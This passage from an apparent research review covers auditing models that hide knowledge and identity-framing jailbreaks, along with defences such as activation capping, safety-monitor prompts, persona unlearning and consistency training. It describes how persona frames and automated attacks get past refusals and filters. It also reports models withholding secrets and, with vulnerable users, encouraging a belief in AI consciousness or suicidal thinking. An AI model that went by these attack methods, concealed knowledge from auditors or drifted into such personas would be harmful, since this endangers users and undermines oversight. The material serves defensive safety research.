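The best method depends on how the model conceals its knowledge and on what the auditor is allowed to do. Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors usually can't see a model's weights or activity before its release. Even prefilling requires control over the start of the reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer.

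| Method | Access needed | Models with implanted secrets | Censored Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the truth | Chat | Little success | Effect differed between the two models |
| Many worked examples | Chat | Little effect | Among the best |
| Prefilling the reply | Start of the reply | Over 90% in two of three settings | More true facts, but more false ones too in the smaller model |
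| Writing the user's side | Raw text | Over 90% in two of three settings | Worse than no method |
| Fine-tuning for honesty | Weights | – | Among the best |
| Reading internal activity | Activity | Some help in two of three settings | Could flag false answers |

The last row covers experiments that used internal activity differently. With the implanted secrets, reading it gave the auditor clues about what the secrets were. With the censored models, Casademunt and colleagues used a probe to detect that an answer was false, but this did not reveal the true answer.

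They trained the probe on pairs in which the model gave the same true statement, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to be inaccurate. The probe did about as well as asking the model to check its own answer on the smaller model, but worse on Qwen3-32B. Lampinen and colleagues found that a long conversation can invert a probe's scores, which is another reason not to rely on a single probe.

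Asking a censored model to check an answer worked surprisingly well if the prompt presented the answer as another model's work. The censored models then came close to the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these topics. Asking a model to confess to its own errors was less reliable, even though the same knowledge was available to it. Qwen3-32B confessed to more mistakes that it hadn't made, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

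False positives matter more in practice than in these tests, because the researchers chose questions that often drew false answers and left out responses that were hard to label. Suppose that a detector flags 90% of false answers and 10% of true ones. If 2% of a model's answers are false, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 0.16.$$

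About five in six flags would then be false alarms. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% would make about 65% of the flags correct, if the detector still caught as many false answers.

### Revelation or invention?

A prompt that presupposes a secret can lead a model to make one up. If an auditor starts the model's reply with a phrase that leads up to a confession, the most natural continuation is a confession, whether or not the model has anything to confess. Likewise, a character introduced as unbiased may accuse a government of something because unbiased characters in such texts usually do.

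The best control is a model that doesn't have the secret. Cywiński and colleagues read the activity of the original models, which hadn't been trained to hold a secret, in the same way and gave the results to the auditor. The results didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it, except in the side-constraint setting, where the original model could already decode some of the instructions. An auditor could use the same control for prefilling. If the original model also completes the sentence with "female" most of the time, the trained model's "female" is weak evidence of withheld knowledge.

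A censored model may have no uncensored version to compare it with. The auditor could instead use the same frame to ask about events that never happened. A model that describes an invented massacre as readily as a real one is responding to the frame. None of the experiments above included this check. Casademunt and colleagues did verify the facts they looked for, but they counted a statement as false only if it contradicted a fact on their list, so they could have missed invented details that contradicted none of those facts.

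Repetition helps rule out lucky guesses, but models can repeat mistakes too, as Gemma did with the Volvo B58. Agreement between methods is better evidence if the methods are prone to different errors. For example, a model might produce the same stereotype both when continuing a prefilled reply and when writing a character in a plain document, whereas fine-tuning on unrelated questions doesn't suggest any particular answer.

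An auditor can also check whether the model's behaviour fits the secret it appears to reveal. The user-gender models gave different advice depending on which user gender they had learned, so if a model answers "female", the advice it gives when nobody mentions gender should suit a female user. An answer that matches nothing else in the model's behaviour is more likely to be made up.

These checks get weaker as cases get closer to the diamond problem, where nobody knows whether the camera is showing the truth and there is no otherwise identical model without the knowledge to compare against. A human simulator could give the same false answer under every frame, and its behaviour would fit that answer wherever people could check. Agreement between frames would then show only that the model reliably predicts what people believe.

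## How is identity framing related to jailbreaks, and what defends against them?

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what this safety training should prevent. Some jailbreaks give the model another identity, exploiting the same sensitivity to context that lets it write a villain's monologue for a novelist or simulate a pupil for a trainee teacher.

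The conditioning account explains why identity framing can work as a jailbreak. The Assistant character refuses requests that many other characters wouldn't, so a frame that makes one of those characters the likely speaker also makes a refusal less likely.

Suppose the Assistant would refuse a harmful request 99% of the time and some other character would refuse it 20% of the time (both numbers are invented). If the frame makes the model 95% likely to answer as the Assistant, and otherwise as the other character, the model refuses about 95% of the time. If the frame lowers that probability to 40%, the model refuses only about 52% of the time. But if training had taught the other character to refuse 90% of the time, the model would still refuse about 94% of the time under the second frame.

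A developer can therefore try to keep the model in its Assistant character or to make every character it plays refuse harmful requests. A separate filter can also check the answer, regardless of which character the model is playing. A model that ignored frames altogether would resist identity-based jailbreaks, but it couldn't play the scholar of 1600.

### Who permits the attempt?

Ordinary framing, authorised elicitation and jailbreaks can use similar wording, but they differ in other ways:

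| | Benign framing | Authorised elicitation | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What blocks the answer | Usually nothing, though the default answer may have a different focus or tone | A failure of recall, or training to withhold | Safety training or filters |
| Who permits the attempt | The developer, as part of normal use | Whoever is responsible for the model or the test | Nobody responsible for the safeguard |
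| What counts as success | The answer fits the requested subject, viewpoint or behaviour | The model shows real knowledge or ability, confirmed by a control | The model gives the forbidden help, which may or may not be correct |

The same input can belong in either of the last two columns. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Most came from experienced testers, through the company's bug bounty programme or the British and American AI safety institutes. Those testers were looking for weaknesses so the company could fix them, but someone who used the same inputs to get help with a weapon would be attacking the model.

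The censored models that Casademunt and colleagues questioned are a borderline case. The researchers had the weights and could run any test they liked, but the developers presumably didn't want the models to answer.

### Finding the Assistant Axis

If identity-based jailbreaks work by moving a model away from the Assistant, the movement should be measurable. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and whale, and answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the residual stream over the answers that expressed each role.

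They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages varied most. The first direction had much the same meaning in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and characters like bards and ghosts at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 that spanned all the roles, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from one end. On the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle.

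This suggested a simpler definition. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the model's average activity as the Assistant and its average activity when fully playing other roles:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}.$$

A response's position along $v$ then indicates how Assistant-like the model is at that point. But even all the persona directions together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity across ordinary chat replies, and much of the rest probably reflects what the replies were about.

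Activation steering along the axis changed who the models claimed to be. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its real name and maker. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to be a human developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose, particularly in Llama and Gemma.

The axis seems to come partly from pre-training. Lu and colleagues took it from two chat models and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often and speakers with a religious purpose less often. This result fits the persona selection model.

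### Which conversations cause drift?

Models can also move away from the Assistant when nobody attempts a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four kinds of topic. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

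Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the model in its Assistant persona. Messages caused drift when they pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked what its experience was like, disclosed emotional distress or asked for a particular author's voice. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous turn. A model can therefore return quickly to the Assistant persona when the user asks for something practical.

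In one example, Qwen accepted the role of someone who sells inside information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activity returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the samples.

Drifting from the Assistant persona made Qwen more likely to give harmful answers, but didn't guarantee them. Lu and colleagues gave the model a role and an unrelated question, then asked something harmful. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, though the correlations were only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the Assistant seems to weaken the model's restraints, and how it then answers depends on the character it has taken on.

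Some of the worst examples involved vulnerable users. In one simulated conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that the model was becoming conscious, even after the user said their family was worried. In another, Llama drifted into the role of a close companion and responded to signs of suicidal thinking with encouragement.

### Limiting the drift

*Activation capping* stops a model from moving too far from the Assistant. At selected layers, software measures the position of the residual stream $h$ along the axis at each token and corrects it if it falls below a limit $\tau$. If $v$ is scaled to length 1,

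$$h' = h - \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0)\, v.$$

With a lower limit of 5, a vector at position 7 on the axis is unchanged and one at position 3 moves to 5. The correction changes only the vector's position along the axis, so most information about the subject should remain.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona chosen to make the model comply. Without a persona, the three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions. With one, they did so between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. The best settings limited 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of the network. They reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, while performance held steady on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. (Anthropic, in its own summary of the research, puts the reduction at roughly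 50%.)

A 60% reduction from those starting rates would still leave harmful answers in about 26% to 35% of attempts. The researchers also chose the layers and limit by comparing results on these same kinds of tests, so the defense might help less against new jailbreaks.

The limit was close to the average position of the Assistant's replies. Many ordinary replies probably fall slightly below that average and get a small push too, so the method may interfere with normal conversation more often than its name suggests. Benchmark scores held steady, which suggests the model kept its abilities, but the benchmarks don't measure whether its fictional villains become less convincing.

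When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations with vulnerable users, the capped models were more measured about AI consciousness and suggested contacting other people. The replays reused the user's original messages, so they can't show how a person would have reacted to the better replies. None of the three models was a frontier model or used reasoning, and the method requires control over the model's internal activity.

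### Defences in the prompt

A safety identity is much easier to add, and it can strengthen a model's tendency to refuse, though it can't easily replace a missing one. Hu and colleagues found that telling a model it was a safety monitor raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of jailbreak tests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. A five-token version produced about half that gain. The two R1 models refused nothing with or without the identity. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training on DeepSeek-R1's text, which contained no safety examples and erased the refusals the original models had learned.

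Anthropic uses this defence on its chat website. It reports that safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with using the model through its API without a system prompt. Such instructions should probably be short, because longer identities tend to reduce accuracy more.

Attention steering could make safety instructions harder for later text to override, but it strengthens whichever instruction someone selects, even a jailbreak. A developer would have to control which text receives the extra attention and check that the model still answers ordinary questions.

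### Making a persona hard to reach

Anyone who runs an open model can delete its system prompt or switch off activation capping. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the weights to make an unwanted persona hard to bring out, even with an explicit request. The edited model may still be able to describe the persona.

The researchers who developed PACE chose five unwanted personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. They paired each with a desirable counterpart, such as a respectful persona for the impolite one. They had the original model answer the same questions in both personas, and used the average difference in its activity as a direction for the unwanted persona. They then used PACE to train the model on 400 pairs of answers for each persona.

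For question $i$, let $s_i^t$ be the position along this direction just before the model answers as the unwanted persona, and let $s_i^c$ be the original model's position before it answers as the counterpart. Training reduces

$$L_{\text{erase}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0,\; s_i^t - s_i^c + m),$$

which reaches zero once every $s_i^t$ is at least a margin $m$ below $s_i^c$. A second term keeps the rest of the activity pointing the same way as the counterpart's, so that the model still has a sensible answer to give. Without that term, the method worked much less well in a test on Gemma.

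The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. A forgetting score of 100 means a judge model detected no sign of the persona. In the attack test, another model made five attempts to bring out the persona for each of 50 questions, and only the most successful attempt counted. General ability is the average score on four standard tests, which was 68.7 before training.

| Persona | Forgetting, original model | Forgetting after PACE | After PACE, under attack | General ability after PACE |
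|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100 | 75.5 | 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100 | 100 | 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100 | 99.0 | 64.3 |

The evil persona scored 91.5 under attack. General ability fell 3 to 5 points in this model. In the two other models that Li and colleagues trained the same way, the change on these four personas ranged from almost nothing to a loss of nearly 6 points.

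High forgetting scores can be misleading because a broken model doesn't express any persona either. In an earlier test, one competing method scored 73.7, but the judge could assess only 19 of its 250 answers. PACE mostly avoided this problem, and its answers were often better than the original model's, although Llama's answers got worse when it unlearned hallucination.

These scores measure manner and attitude, not whether the model gives dangerous help. A model that can no longer play an evil character might still explain something harmful in a polite voice. Further training might also bring the persona back, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed very little training to restore locked abilities.

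### Making refusals independent of the frame

Another approach trains the model to respond to a harmful request in the same way however someone presents it, without altering the personas. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) used about 100 pairs, each with a plain harmful request and a version rewritten to get past a refusal, plus 100 harmless prompts to preserve ordinary behaviour.

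After training, most of the five reasoning models tested resisted nearly all attacks, including those that adapted to the defence. A related training method did much worse once the attacks could adapt. General usefulness stayed roughly the same. The defence is meant to make refusal depend much more on the request than on the frame, which in principle leaves the model free to role-play when the request is harmless.

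OpenAI also credits training for the robustness of its latest model. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap could come from the test itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company generated its fixed set of jailbreaks by attacking earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise familiar attacks.

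The fixed tests are grouped by subject (biology, violence and cybersecurity), so they don't show how well Astra resists role-play in particular. The closest measure is perhaps a test of whether users can override the developer's instructions, where OpenAI reports that the defence succeeds 99.99% of the time.

A high refusal rate for single attempts can also overstate how well a model resists repeated ones. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a model would withstand ten attempts only $0.915^{10}$, or about 41%, of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but OpenAI's multi-turn tests reflect the same concern, since a model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in every attempt.

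### Can another frame undo the defence?

If framing a model as a "safety monitor" makes refusal more likely by changing who seems to be speaking, another identity can presumably make refusal less likely in the same way. Lu and colleagues' results support this, with a persona raising the rate of harmful answers from under 5% to over 65%. But those personas were in the system prompt, which most people using a chat website can't edit. A safety identity placed there is harder to displace if training has taught the model to prioritize the developer's instructions.

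The usual reply is that defences outside the prompt don't share this weakness. A user can't remove an activation limit by arguing or assign a separate filter a new persona. Changes to the weights also stay in place whatever the system prompt contains.

That is an advantage, but the user's text still determines the activity that a limit corrects and the answer that a filter reads, so an attacker can search for text that gets past them. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), filters on the model's output nearly eliminated some attacks but left others about as successful as before. Zhu and colleagues tested an automated attack on three Claude models protected by Anthropic's classifiers, using 25 harmful biology prompts, and 92% to 100% of the exchanges got through. PACE also lost some of its effect under repeated attempts.

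Moving a defence out of the prompt removes one way to defeat it but leaves others, which is a good reason to combine defences. OpenAI, for example, uses refusals, classifiers and later checks for misuse. Combining defences helps most when an attack that defeats one is likely to fail against another.

### Are jailbroken answers accurate?

Getting past a refusal doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the difference by making models refuse harmless questions in maths and biology, where they could check the answers. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to overcome the refusals. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

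$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when the model answers under the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The second accuracy excludes refusals, so a jailbreak that often fails to prevent them doesn't score lower for that reason. The tax reached 92% in maths for one method but was close to zero for others that prevented refusals about as well.

To test a model with real safety training, Nikolić and colleagues reworded school maths problems to mention dangerous things, such as counting bombs. They also wrote versions about harmless oddities, such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model solved in this harmless form. This was a good control because strange wording alone could have caused mistakes.

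Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in more capable models. Across five science tests, Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning lost 7.7%. Most of their jailbreaks disguised the text in code, which weaker models often failed to decode. With role-play and other methods that left the text readable, every model above Haiku lost less than 10%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

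Losses were smaller on questions that mainly required recall than on those that required reasoning. The average loss was 12.0% on the biology test that depended least on reasoning, compared with 21.8% on the test that depended on it most. The strongest models lost almost nothing when recalling facts. Safety training had therefore taught the models to refuse while leaving their knowledge largely intact, much as the password-locked models kept abilities that they didn't show.
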